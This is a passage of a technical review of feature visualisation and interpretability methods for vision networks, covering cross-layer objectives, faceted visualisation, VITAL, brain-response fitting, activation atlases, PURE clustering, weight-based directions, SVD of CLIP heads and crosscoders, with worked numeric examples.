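One cause of imbalance is that layers have different numbers of positions. In InceptionV1, mixed3b has 28 × 28 positions and mixed5a has 7 × 7. If the objectives add up activations over all positions, a mixed3b channel contributes 16 times as many numbers as a mixed5a channel (784 versus 49). Averaging over positions removes this difference. The default channel objective in Lucent, a version of Lucid for PyTorch, does this.

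Objectives for whole layers have the same problem with the number of channels. TensorFlow's *DeepDream* tutorial takes the mean activation of each chosen layer before adding the layers together, so that large layers don't outweigh small ones. In *Deep Dream*, fchollet (2016) squared the activations of four Inception V3 layers, divided each layer's total by its number of activations, and weighted the layers by 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, from earliest to latest. These weights are a matter of taste, and users can change them to get new visual effects.

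That code also divides the combined gradient by its average size. This keeps the steps from becoming too large or too small, but it does not balance the layers, because it scales every layer's contribution by the same amount.

Averaging does not correct for differences in activation size, which distort a sum across layers just as they do within one layer. Squaring makes this worse. If typical activations are 20 in one layer and 2 in another, squaring increases the ratio between them from 10:1 to 100:1.

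A paper on generating textures, quoted in the forum thread *Normalizing output from neural network loss function*, removed such differences by rescaling the network so that every filter had a mean activation of 1. If a filter's mean is 20, its weights and bias are divided by 20, and the weights that the next layer applies to its output are multiplied by 20. The network's output stays the same because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive *c*. Activations taken before the ReLU may have a negative or near-zero mean, so scaling by their standard deviation is safer.

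Another option is to divide each term by the score it reaches alone, much as Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle did for pairs of neurons within a layer. For the Lucid pair, this changes the ranking of the two images considered above:

| Fluffy channel | Art channel | Plain sum | Sum after dividing by 791 and 1,147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 1,147 | 1,273 | 1.16 |
| 791 | 482 | 1,273 | 1.42 |

The plain sum has no preference between them, while the rescaled sum favours the mixture.

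Rescaling the objectives cannot remove the effect of receptive fields. A unit in mixed3a responds to at most about 7 per cent of the image's area, so the optimiser can improve a mixed3a texture patch by patch. A unit in mixed4b can respond to the whole image, and raising its activation may require distant pixels to change together. When the two objectives are added, the texture will probably spread over the image first, and the larger pattern then has to form out of it. Equal weights therefore do not give two layers equal influence, though the result may be what someone making pictures wants.

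Mixed4b also takes its input from mixed4a, so raising the art channel can directly raise or lower the fluffy one. Two channels in the same layer are computed in parallel and don't have this direct effect on each other.

### One channel, several facets

A second layer can also help to show the facets of a single channel, which are the distinct kinds of image that the same neuron responds to. A detector for dog heads may respond to heads turned left, right or forward, and a detector for grocery shops to the outside and inside of a shop. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes neurons with facets from polysemantic neurons by whether the different cases share a meaning. A neuron for knives, forks and spoons has facets, while one for dice and poetry is polysemantic. The paper calls this distinction subjective because nobody has defined "shared meaning".

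Facets are especially common in CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". They checked 50 neurons in the last convolutional layer of one version of CLIP and judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88 per cent) and another 18 per cent polysemantic with interpretable facets. They could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

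For such neurons, ordinary feature visualisation produces either an incoherent picture of several facets on top of one another or a picture of only one facet. Goh and colleagues suspected that which result appears depends on whether the facets inhibit each other inside the network, as the left-facing and right-facing parts of InceptionV1's dog-head detector do.

An earlier remedy was the diversity term that revealed the cats, foxes and cars of unit 55. For each of the images optimised together, the program computes a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of their activations, summed over all positions. The matrix records which channels are active together but not where. The diversity term penalises the cosine similarity between the matrices of different images. The term must be scaled by hand, because a cosine similarity is never more than 1 while a channel's score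 can exceed 1,000. Lucid multiplies it by 100.

In *Feature Visualization*, the diversity term corrected a first impression of channel 143 in mixed4a. A single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur, supported this. For channel 9 of mixed5a, the diversity term produced several types of ball.

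However, pushing the images to differ can add things unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes. It also does not guarantee a natural division. For example, the images for the ball channel did not cleanly separate footballs from golf balls or tennis balls.

### Steering towards a chosen facet

Goh and colleagues' method, faceted feature visualisation, replaces this undirected search with one guided by a theme that the researcher picks. As with a concept activation vector, the researcher first trains a linear probe on a lower layer to separate images of the theme, such as faces, from ordinary photographs. The probe's weights form a vector *w*. The researcher then optimises an image for a higher neuron, with an extra term that uses *w*.

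The training photographs for the architecture, indoor scene and nature probes came from SUN397, a collection of scenes. The probe for poses used marked regions of photographs from VOC2012, and the probe for faces used two sets of portraits, FairFace and Flickr-Faces-HQ. The method also works with themes such as text and logos.

Let *g*(*x*) be the lower layer's activations for image *x*, and let *f* be the rest of the computation, from those activations up to the chosen neuron. The objective is

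*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w*·(*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and ∇*f* is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the lower layer. The product in brackets, activation times gradient, is the attribution introduced at the start. The extra term applies the probe to the lower units' estimated contributions to the neuron instead of their activations.

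It would be simpler to maximise a plain sum across the two layers, *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w*·*g*(*x*). Suppose the lower layer has two units with activations *g* = (4, 3), the probe's weights are *w* = (1, 1), and the gradient is ∇*f* = (0.5, 0). The extra term in the plain sum is 4 + 3 = 7. The filtered term, which also multiplies each unit's contribution by its gradient, is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0 = 2. The second unit belongs to the theme but has no effect on the neuron, so it adds nothing to the filtered term.

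The next table shows how much the whole objective changes when a lower unit's activation rises by 1, if the gradient stays the same.

| Lower unit | *w* | ∇*f* | Plain sum | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the theme and excites the neuron | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Fits the theme, no effect on the neuron | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Fits the theme but inhibits the neuron | 1 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
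| Opposes the theme and inhibits the neuron | −1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

With the plain sum, the optimiser can score well by drawing a face that the neuron ignores, or even one that inhibits it. The filter prevents both. The last row shows a weakness of the filter. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so the extra term rewards a unit that is absent from the theme and inhibits the neuron. Here that reward only cancels the loss in the neuron's own activation, but with a larger probe weight, the optimiser would gain by raising the unit's activation.

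Goh and colleagues preferred the filtered version because its images were far better in practice. They believed the gradient reduces the influence of irrelevant activations. They also reported a dramatic improvement from using the same product in the diversity term. They supported both judgements with pictures rather than measurements.

The formula has no separate weight for the theme, so the theme's influence depends on the length of *w*, which in turn depends on how the researcher trained the probe. A faceted image also cannot establish that its theme matters to the neuron, since the researcher chose the theme. If a neuron responds strongly to text and weakly to faces, the face theme may still produce a face. Comparing the neuron's activation for the faceted image with its activation for an image made without the theme would show how much the theme lowered the activation.

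Photographs provide another check. For a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the team labelled about 650 images from across its full range of activation. More than 90 per cent of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations related to him. Images of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, activated it more weakly. An image optimised for the highest activation would probably not show these weaker associations.

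### Fitting the weights to brain responses

In all these sums, a person chose each layer's weight. The weights can instead be fitted to data if there is something outside the network to predict. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) fitted weights across most of Inception V3 to recordings of human brain activity, then tested the optimised images in new scans.

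The recordings came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, here about 3 millimetres wide. Six people had watched two hours of film clips in the scanner, plus nine minutes of other clips that the researchers kept for testing.

Shinkle and Lescroart ran the same clips through Inception V3 and recorded activations at 21 points, from the first convolution to the class outputs. These layers have different numbers of positions, so their activations do not line up. Shinkle and Lescroart therefore shrank each layer's activations to a grid of *S* × *S* positions, where *S* is √(5,000/*C*) rounded down and *C* is the number of channels. A layer with 64 channels keeps an 8 × 8 grid for each channel, or 4,096 numbers, while one with 768 channels keeps a 2 × 2 grid for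 each, or 3,072 numbers. This roughly equalises the layers' sizes, but layers with many channels lose most of their information about position. Across the 21 points, each film frame produced about 78,000 numbers.

For each voxel, ridge regression then found the weights that best predicted its response. Two hours of scanning at one measurement every two seconds gives only 3,600 measurements, so there are more than 20 features for each one and countless sets of weights would fit perfectly. Ridge regression chooses among them by penalising large weights. With *X* as the table of features and *y* as the voxel's responses, the weights are

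β = (*X*ᵀ*X* + α*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers chose α separately for each voxel by testing 15 values on held-out parts of the data. The penalty does not make the scale problem disappear. If the features have different scales, one with large activations needs only a small weight to make the same contribution, so the penalty favours it.

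They standardised each fitted weight vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtracted the average vector of all voxels or, for whole regions, of the five regions under study. They scaled the result to length 1 and used it as the target. For example, if two regions had the weights (2, 1) and (2, −1), subtracting their average of (2, 0) would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1). The image for a region therefore shows what distinguishes it from the others, which need not be what activates it most.

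The images for single voxels matched what neuroscientists already knew. Voxels in V2, an early visual area, produced high-contrast patches at the expected places in the visual field. Voxels in areas that respond to faces produced eyes and mouths, and those in areas that respond to scenes, buildings and streets. Some voxels outside the established areas produced scenes or upright bodies. The scene voxels lie where another team had recently reported a new scene area, but the body voxels still need experimental confirmation.

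For the new scans, Shinkle and Lescroart optimised images for five regions. They tested whether each region responded more strongly to the images optimised for it than to those made for the other four. Subjects 1 and 2 saw images based on their own brain data. In another experiment, four people saw images based on the averaged data of four others.

| Region | Known for responding to | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Images from other people's data |
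|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Simple patterns | Not significant | Not significant | Significant |
| LO | Objects | Not significant | Not significant | No advantage |
| FFA | Faces | Significant | Significant | Significant |
| EBA | Bodies | Significant | Not significant | Significant |
| RSC | Scenes | Significant | Not significant | Higher, but not significant |

In each of the two subjects, four of the five regions responded most strongly to their own images. Only four of the ten comparisons across both subjects were statistically significant, compared with an expected 0.5 if the images had no effect. The face area was the only region that passed every test, and the object area LO passed none.

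This is a more direct test than most optimised images get, because the response came from a brain rather than from the network that produced the image. The result supports the fitted direction as a whole, but it does not show that combining layers helped, because the researchers did not scan people viewing images from a single-layer version. One layer could have supplied most of the useful weight for a given region.

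Earlier work suggests that one layer can be enough to target a single brain area. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, optimised images for recording sites in macaque V4, a middle stage of the visual system. They reported driving the sites beyond their natural levels of activity and controlling groups of sites, though not perfectly.

A shorter account, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*, describes an early version that used only the third convolutional layer of AlexNet. The team first measured the responses to 640 naturalistic images and used half of them to fit a linear map from that layer to each site. They then tried two objectives on 62 reliable sites in two monkeys:

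| Objective | Sites driven above their maximum for the 640 images |
|---|---|
| Raise the target site | 41 of 62 (66%) |
| Raise the target site and hold the others at their baseline | 19 of 62 (31%) |

The second objective combines competing demands, and for 21 sites the optimiser found no image that the model predicted would work. But the images that did work were generally more selective for their target.

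Bashivan and colleagues compared their images with the strongest natural responses they had recorded. Shinkle and Lescroart compared optimised images only with one another, so one of their five sets could activate the face area more than the other four and still activate it less than a photograph of a face. Using many layers lets one model cover both early and late visual areas, and Shinkle and Lescroart's model predicted responses to the held-out clips well in both.

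### Matching distributions across layers

Another way to use several layers is to make the image's activations similar to those of real photographs instead of as large as possible. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does this to avoid the repeated patterns that ordinary feature visualisation produces. The references for a class are 50 random photographs of it, and those for a neuron inside the network are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

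At each chosen layer, VITAL compares the distribution of every channel's activations in the new image with the distribution in the reference images. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations (5, 1, 4, 2) in the new image and (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 6) in two reference images.

1. Sort each reference from lowest to highest: (0, 0, 0, 8) and (0, 0, 2, 6).
2. Average the sorted lists: (0, 0, 1, 7).
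3. Give the highest value, 7, to the position where the new image is most active, the next highest to its second most active position, and so on. The targets are (7, 0, 1, 0).
4. Compute the mean squared difference between the activations and the targets: (4 + 1 + 9 + 4)/4 = 4.5.

The optimiser lowers this number by making the strongest response stronger and the other three weaker. This replaces several moderate copies of a pattern with one clear copy, as in the references. But the method ignores where the activations occur, so shuffling their positions would not change the result. Görgün and colleagues blame this kind of matching for the loss of local detail in some images, such as a distorted Persian cat.

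The total is the sum of the differences from all chosen layers, so each layer again needs a weight. In ResNet-50, matching only early layers gave colours and textures, while matching later ones gave more shape but also more noise. The first and last blocks together produced good images, though the final version used all five. Most layers had a weight of 1, but the team set the last block's weight to 100 for one network and 0.1 for another, and none of these values follows from a general rule.

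For neurons inside the network, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance before matching. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that starts with the target neuron's activation and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. If photographs of animals often contain grass, the reference images for a neuron that responds to ears will include grass, but units that respond to grass should have little relevance to that neuron. Goh and colleagues' filter works on the same principle.

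Relevance can remove parts of an image that people find useful. In the image for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, it left only the cap. That may be closer to what the network uses, but people recognise a mushroom more easily with its stem, so the standard class images don't use relevance.

The method can also target a direction. It finds the position in each reference where the activations align best with the direction, uses the direction's weights as the starting relevance there, and propagates that relevance backwards. For directions connected with the class "rabbit", the images showed a face, an ear, fur, grass and a flat surface.

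Dividing the references into clusters separates the meanings of a polysemantic channel. One ResNet-50 channel produced a burrito for one cluster and a dog's body for another, and a second channel produced a mattress and a racing car. Unlike the diversity term, this method bases its divisions on real photographs.

### How well people and networks recognise the images

Görgün and colleagues made three images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked whether two networks recognised the class. One was the network they had visualised and the other was CLIP, which had no part in making the images. The results for ResNet-50 were:

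| Method | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier parameterisation (the 2017 approach) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion also uses activation statistics, but it maximises the class score too. ResNet-50 assigns all of DeepInversion's images to the intended class, but CLIP does so much less often, so the network's own classification is a poor guide to whether an image is recognisable. CLIP is also an imperfect guide. For one vision transformer, it correctly classified 68.2 per cent of VITAL's images but only 64.8 per cent of the real photographs, so a typical-looking image can evidently be easier to classify than a real one.

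For 90 neurons inside ResNet-50, the team compared the activations that the images produced with those of the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. Images from VITAL, which does not maximise activation, activated the neuron more strongly than the photographs in about 56 per cent of comparisons. The figures were 31 per cent for the Fourier method and 26 per cent for MACO, both of which maximise activation.

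In a three-part study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a class name, rated how well images for inner neurons matched photographs that activate those neurons, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best in all three parts. The second part favours VITAL because it builds its images from photographs of the same kind as those shown to participants. The free descriptions are stronger evidence. A language model measured how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods.

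In a second study, 42 people used the images to predict how parts of the network would respond to altered photographs, such as ones with an area covered. For inner neurons, 95.2 per cent of answers were correct with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL would have had eight more correct answers than MACO. For classes, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 per cent and MACO 92.9 per cent. People can therefore use images from the older methods better than those images' low recognition scores suggest.

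### What reference images change

Plain activation maximisation has an advantage over photographs because it adds only what raises the target's activation. VITAL loses part of this advantage because it matches the activations of reference photographs. If every reference photograph of a horse contains grass, VITAL will put grass in the image whether or not the horse neuron responds to grass.

The dependence is greater for classes, because the standard version of VITAL never uses the class logit. It matches earlier layers to photographs selected by class label, so scrambling the weights that lead to the logit would not change the image. For the horse class, the image shows how the network's earlier layers represent horse photographs, and a separate test is needed to show that the horse logit responds to it.

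The 99.9 per cent accuracy is such a test, but another of the team's experiments shows how little it can detect. They contaminated the references for each class with photographs from outside it:

| Photographs from outside the class | Recognised by ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 56.2% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 47.3% |

The images became clearly worse, but ResNet-50 still recognised nearly all of them, so a high score from the network under study does not show that everything in an image belongs to the target. Using reference photographs from ImageNet's test set instead of its training set lowered CLIP's score only to 61.6 per cent, so the method does not depend on the network having already seen them.

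Relevance weighting reduces the problem for inner neurons, provided that the attribution is right. Görgün and colleagues avoided image generators because a generator can add content of its own. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* compared methods on 100 randomly selected features of a sparse autoencoder, and the images from DiffExplainer, which uses a generator, often drifted to subjects that matched neither the features' top photographs nor the images from MACO. VITAL is unlikely to drift in this way because it uses a feature's top photographs as references, but this also means that agreement with those photographs is not independent evidence that the image is right.

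For example, VITAL's images for one of the most relevant neurons for the class "pineapple" contained groups of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples show several fruits together. But the same photographs could have put the groups into the references even if the neuron responds to the skin of a single pineapple. Measuring the neuron's activation on photographs of one pineapple, and on groups of other fruit, would distinguish between the two explanations.

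## Can the connections between layers reveal better directions?

Faceted feature visualisation and VITAL use the connections between layers to improve the image for a target already chosen. These connections may also help choose the target. The optimiser can target any direction in a layer, but directions differ in how they relate to the rest of the network. Earlier layers may build one direction out of parts that belong together, and later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Several methods are therefore based on the assumption that a direction is more likely to be meaningful if earlier layers build it, or later layers use it, as a single unit.

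### Directions that support a class

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues estimated each activation vector *h*'s contribution to each class logit as *h*·*g*, where *g* is the gradient of that logit with respect to *h*. This is the attribution product described earlier, summed over all the channels at one position. The average over a cell's vectors shows which classes the cell tends to support.

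Both *h* and *g* could serve as target directions, but they would give different images. If *h* = (6, 1) and *g* = (0.1, 2), the contribution is 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. An image for *h* would show mostly channel 1, although most of the contribution comes from channel 2. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gives a third candidate, (0.6, 2), which weights each channel by its contribution. Carter and colleagues optimised their images for averages of *h* and used the contributions to label and select cells.

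The estimate is exact in mixed5b, where the logits are linear functions of the activations, and approximate in earlier layers. In the earliest layers, the average contributions are very small and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence of the class without its surroundings.

In the fireboat example, three clusters of cells in mixed4d support the class, and they show windows, cranes and water. But the windows support "streetcar" even more strongly. Suppose windows add 2 to the fireboat logit and 3 to the streetcar logit, while cranes and water each add 2 to the fireboat logit and nothing to the streetcar logit. Windows alone then favour the streetcar, but all three together favour the fireboat by 6 to 3. The network seems to use windows as a part shared by both classes, so a researcher who wants to visualise "fireboat" in mixed4d needs to combine the three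 clusters.

The contents of the atlas therefore depend on how its cells are selected. One version keeps only the activations that support the chosen class more than any other class, which would remove the windows from the fireboat's atlas. Another version selects activations by the size of their contribution to the chosen class, so it keeps shared parts like the windows. For the class "snorkel", this can include fish, which often appear with snorkellers but may support another class more.

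Carter and colleagues picked the fireboat and streetcar cells by hand. Averaging also hides context, since the same windows may support one class on water and another on a street. Still, the atlas helped them explain a mistake in which a picture of a baseball changed the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

### From a sentence to channel weights

In CLIP, a sentence can take the place of the class. The image encoder and the text encoder meet in a dot product, which Goh and colleagues simplified to

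*x*ᵀ*Wt* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*t*‖)

Here *x* holds the activations of the image encoder's last convolutional layer, *t* is the vector for a text, and *W* is a matrix of learned weights. For a fixed text, *Wt* is a list of weights for the image neurons. If *t* = (1, 2) and the rows of *W* for three image neurons are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, −1), the weights are 2, 3 and −2.

This gives a direction for anything someone can describe, without example photographs. It could supply a candidate for the San Francisco direction that OpenAI's researchers suspected existed but did not find as a neuron.

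Goh and colleagues used the method to find out how CLIP represents emotions that have no neuron of their own. They took a list of emotion words and put each into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}". They computed *Wt* for every sentence, then used sparse logistic regression to find a few neurons that best told the emotions apart. The results read like sums:

| Emotion | Neurons |
|---|---|
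| Jealous | Success + grumpy |
| Bored | Relaxed + grumpy |
| Surprised | Celebration + shock |
| Intimate | Soft smile + heart − sick |

The sums simplify the underlying calculation. The formula leaves out where things appear in the image, although CLIP combines the positions with an attention step that is not linear in general. The team called this approximation "somewhat extreme". They also removed by hand the neurons that respond to pairs of letters or words. Because the regression is designed to find differences between emotions, it can drop whatever they share. "Success + grumpy" therefore describes what separates jealousy from the other words on the list, which may be only part of what CLIP associates with jealousy.

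To check the approximation, the team gave the network a blank image, increased the activation of the strongest neuron in each sum and confirmed that the logit for the emotion word went up. This tests individual neurons rather than the whole sum. A separate experiment suggests how much a short sum can leave out. A classifier that used an average of only three CLIP neurons per ImageNet class had the right class among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time.

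Some of the weights also reflect associations that don't belong in a definition of the emotion. The combination for "confident" included a neuron for being overweight, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture, which Goh and colleagues regarded as spurious correlations. An image optimised for such a direction might accurately show what CLIP uses but still depict the emotion poorly.

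### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Attribution can also run from a neuron to the layer before it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, used this to split polysemantic neurons. They assumed that a different set of earlier neurons activates a neuron for each of its meanings. The method works as follows for neuron *k*.

1. Find the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, compute the attribution of every neuron *i* in the previous layer, *R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ.
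3. Group the 100 lists of attributions with k-means, usually into two clusters.
4. Treat the centre of each cluster as a "virtual neuron".
5. Assign any new image to the virtual neuron whose centre is closest to the image's own attributions.

Suppose a neuron adds up the activations for fur and maze patterns and ignores grass:

| Image | Earlier activations (fur, maze, grass) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
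| Dog on grass | (5, 0, 8) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Maze on grass | (0, 5, 8) | (0, 5, 0) |

The activations for the dog on grass are closer to those for the maze (a distance of 7.1) than to those for the other dog (8). But the two dogs have identical attributions, because grass contributes nothing to this neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the next-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all trained on ImageNet. They compared it with clustering the same images by the activations of the neuron's own layer. As a near-ideal reference, they also clustered cropped versions of the images with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They measured the distances between the crops in CLIP's embedding space, where good clusters should be compact and far apart.

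In the paper's charts of these distances, PURE separated the images better than the activations did and came close to DINOv2. It also did better than the activations in all three networks, for every number of clusters from two to five. In one case, it separated printed letters from orcas. For a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the activations were misleading because they also varied with the aeroplanes and boats in the photographs.

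Clustering made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in this layer of ResNet-50. The researcher also has to choose the number of clusters, and two were too few for a neuron with three meanings. The team used CLIP instead of human judges throughout and listed human feedback as future work.

A virtual neuron cannot be optimised in the usual way, because it is not a weighted sum of channels. It is a typical pattern of attributions, and the network never computes an activation for it. Dreyer and colleagues illustrated virtual neurons with cropped photographs. However, a researcher could optimise

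*a*ₖ + λ *r*·*R*

where *r* is the cluster's centre scaled to length 1 and *R* is the list of attributions for the image. In the example, *r* is (1, 0, 0) for dogs. With λ = 1, an image of fur that raises the neuron to 6 scores 12, while a maze pattern that does the same scores 6. This is faceted feature visualisation with the cluster's centre in place of the probe's weights, so nobody has to name the facet or collect images of it. It would also inherit that method's weaknesses, such as rewarding a combination of two negative numbers.

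### Reading directions from the weights

All the methods so far need images or sentences, but the weights do not depend on either. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) looked for directions in the weights that connect one layer of InceptionV1 to another.

Their simplest method takes the weights of one neuron at one position of its filter. These form a vector with one entry per channel of the previous layer, which the optimiser can use as a target direction. Doing this for every position gives a grid of images. For the car detector, the grid has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But if a neuron responds to two very different things at the same position, their weights are mixed in one vector, so the image cannot separate them.

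Voss and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which others had used on activations, to the weights of groups of similar neurons. For six neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, two factors explained much of how the neurons work, one for high-frequency patterns and one for low-frequency patterns. Each neuron arranges these factors differently in space.

The high-frequency factor combines several channels of an earlier layer, and the five largest weights are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55. This direction is therefore more than 50 degrees from its strongest channel, so an image for any single channel would miss much of it.

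When the relevant connection spanned several layers, Voss and colleagues multiplied the layers' weights together, ignoring the rectifiers, and called the result expanded weights. These weights showed that a detector for black-and-white centres responds to an absence of colour in the middle, which was harder to see one layer at a time.

Expanded weights can also hide a strong connection. Let *d* be how much finer the detail is on the left side of a patch than on the right. One detector computes ReLU(*d*), another computes ReLU(−*d*), and a third neuron adds the two. If *d* is 5 or −5, the third neuron's activation is 5. Without the rectifiers, the sum is *d* − *d* = 0, so the expanded weight is zero. The team found this kind of cancellation in a real boundary detector in mixed3b.

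They presented these results as examples and did not compare the factors with other directions. They also warned that factors can be polysemantic. For a boundary detector, the basic version of the method puts the two opposite kinds of transition into a single factor.

### What a singular direction is

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that a layer's weights amplify most. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

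output 1 = 3*x*₁  
output 2 = 4*x*₁ + 5*x*₂

The table shows how much this layer lengthens four different inputs.

| Input | Output | Length of output ÷ length of input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (3, 9) | 6.7 |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | 2.2 |

The layer amplifies the sum of the two input channels three times as much as their difference, although the channels look equally important individually because it multiplies the length of each by 5. The sum grows by a factor of 6.7 and the difference by 2.2, which are the largest and smallest factors for any input. The sum and difference are at right angles to each other, and so are their outputs.

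These properties define the SVD. The input directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, are the right singular vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂. The output directions, (0.32, 0.95) and (0.95, −0.32), are the left singular vectors *u*₁ and *u*₂. The factors 6.7 and 2.2 are the singular values *s*₁ and *s*₂. For any matrix *W*,

*Wv*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, applied this to image classifiers. They wrote each filter of a convolutional layer as one row of a matrix, so a right singular vector describes a pattern in the patch that the filters receive. They then optimised images for singular directions, using the random transformations from *Feature Visualization*. Since *s*ᵢ*v*ᵢ·*x* equals *u*ᵢ·*Wx*, their objective is the usual weighted sum of channels before the rectifier, with *u*ᵢ as the weights. To optimise for several singular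 directions at once, they used a weighted sum of the objectives.

To decide which directions to visualise, they recorded how strongly each class activated each direction. They counted a direction as significant for a class if most of that class's images activated it strongly. In a small network for handwritten digits, the visualisations of the strongest directions in a later layer contained an S-curve and a figure eight. In the seventh convolutional layer of VGG-16, another image classifier, the visualisations associated with animals had softer edges than those associated with vehicles.

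Praggastis and colleagues judged these images by eye and did not compare them with images for single channels or random directions. They warned that summing the signal over all positions can spread it across the image, so they checked the images against photographs.

SVD is also limited to at most one direction per output channel, and these directions are all at right angles to each other. In the earlier example of superposition, a cat feature added (1, 0) and a car feature added (1, 1). These are 45 degrees apart, so SVD could never return both. A sparse autoencoder can return both because its directions may lie at any angle, and it can have more directions than channels.

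### Singular directions in CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) applies SVD to the attention heads of a CLIP vision transformer. An attention head moves information between patches of the image. One part of the head determines which patches the information comes from, and a weight matrix determines what the head passes on. The SVD of this matrix gives pairs of directions. In each pair, the head responds to one direction and adds the other to the network's running total.

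The team studied the last four layers, which have 16 heads each and 64 pairs per head, or 4,096 pairs in all. They projected each output direction into the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, then described it as a sum of a few words or phrases from a list of 1.35 million. The strongest direction of one head was about red, with phrases such as "pink red" and "red telephone". Another was about winter, and a third was about pairs, with phrases such as "two girls" and "comedy duos".

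Their algorithm favours phrases that resemble those already chosen. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then rated how well the phrases fit together, so the good ratings partly result from the algorithm's design. Better evidence is that CLIP's accuracy hardly changed when the team replaced the last layer's singular vectors with versions rebuilt from the phrases. However, even 50 phrases did not fully rebuild every vector, and the researchers suspect that some vectors contain information with no meaning to people.

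They also tested the directions by editing the network. In the Waterbirds collection, many birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. They used GPT-5-mini to find singular vectors related to backgrounds or locations and set their singular values to zero.

| Edit | Correct overall | Correct in the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove random singular vectors | 72.0% | 45.1% |
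| Remove whole attention heads | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove background singular vectors | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that the chosen directions carry information about backgrounds. But removing whole heads achieved most of the improvement, so the finer division added only a little. Removing violent and sexual content worked less well. When the query was an unsafe text, the edited network retrieved the matching safe content 29.5 per cent of the time, up from 29.3 per cent before the edit.

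Gentile and colleagues illustrated the directions with photographs from a large collection rather than optimised images. To optimise an image, one must also account for the sign, because reversing both vectors of a pair leaves the weights unchanged. The SVD alone therefore cannot determine whether a direction stands for "red" or its opposite. The method needs no images to find the directions, but matching them to words involves subtracting the average embedding of a large image collection, according to the supplement to *From Weights to Concepts*.

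### One dictionary for many layers

SVD handles one set of weights at a time. A crosscoder looks for features that persist through several layers. It is a sparse autoencoder with a single list of features for all of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, computed the strength of feature *i* as

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*₁·*a*₁ + *e*₂·*a*₂ + … + *b*)

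where *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the activations of the different layers and each *e* is a learned list of weights for one layer. The crosscoder then uses the same features to rebuild the activations of every layer, with a separate direction for each feature in each layer. Training is otherwise much like that of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

The team trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, which suggests that the layers share much of their structure. In large training runs, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the autoencoders to reach the same loss.

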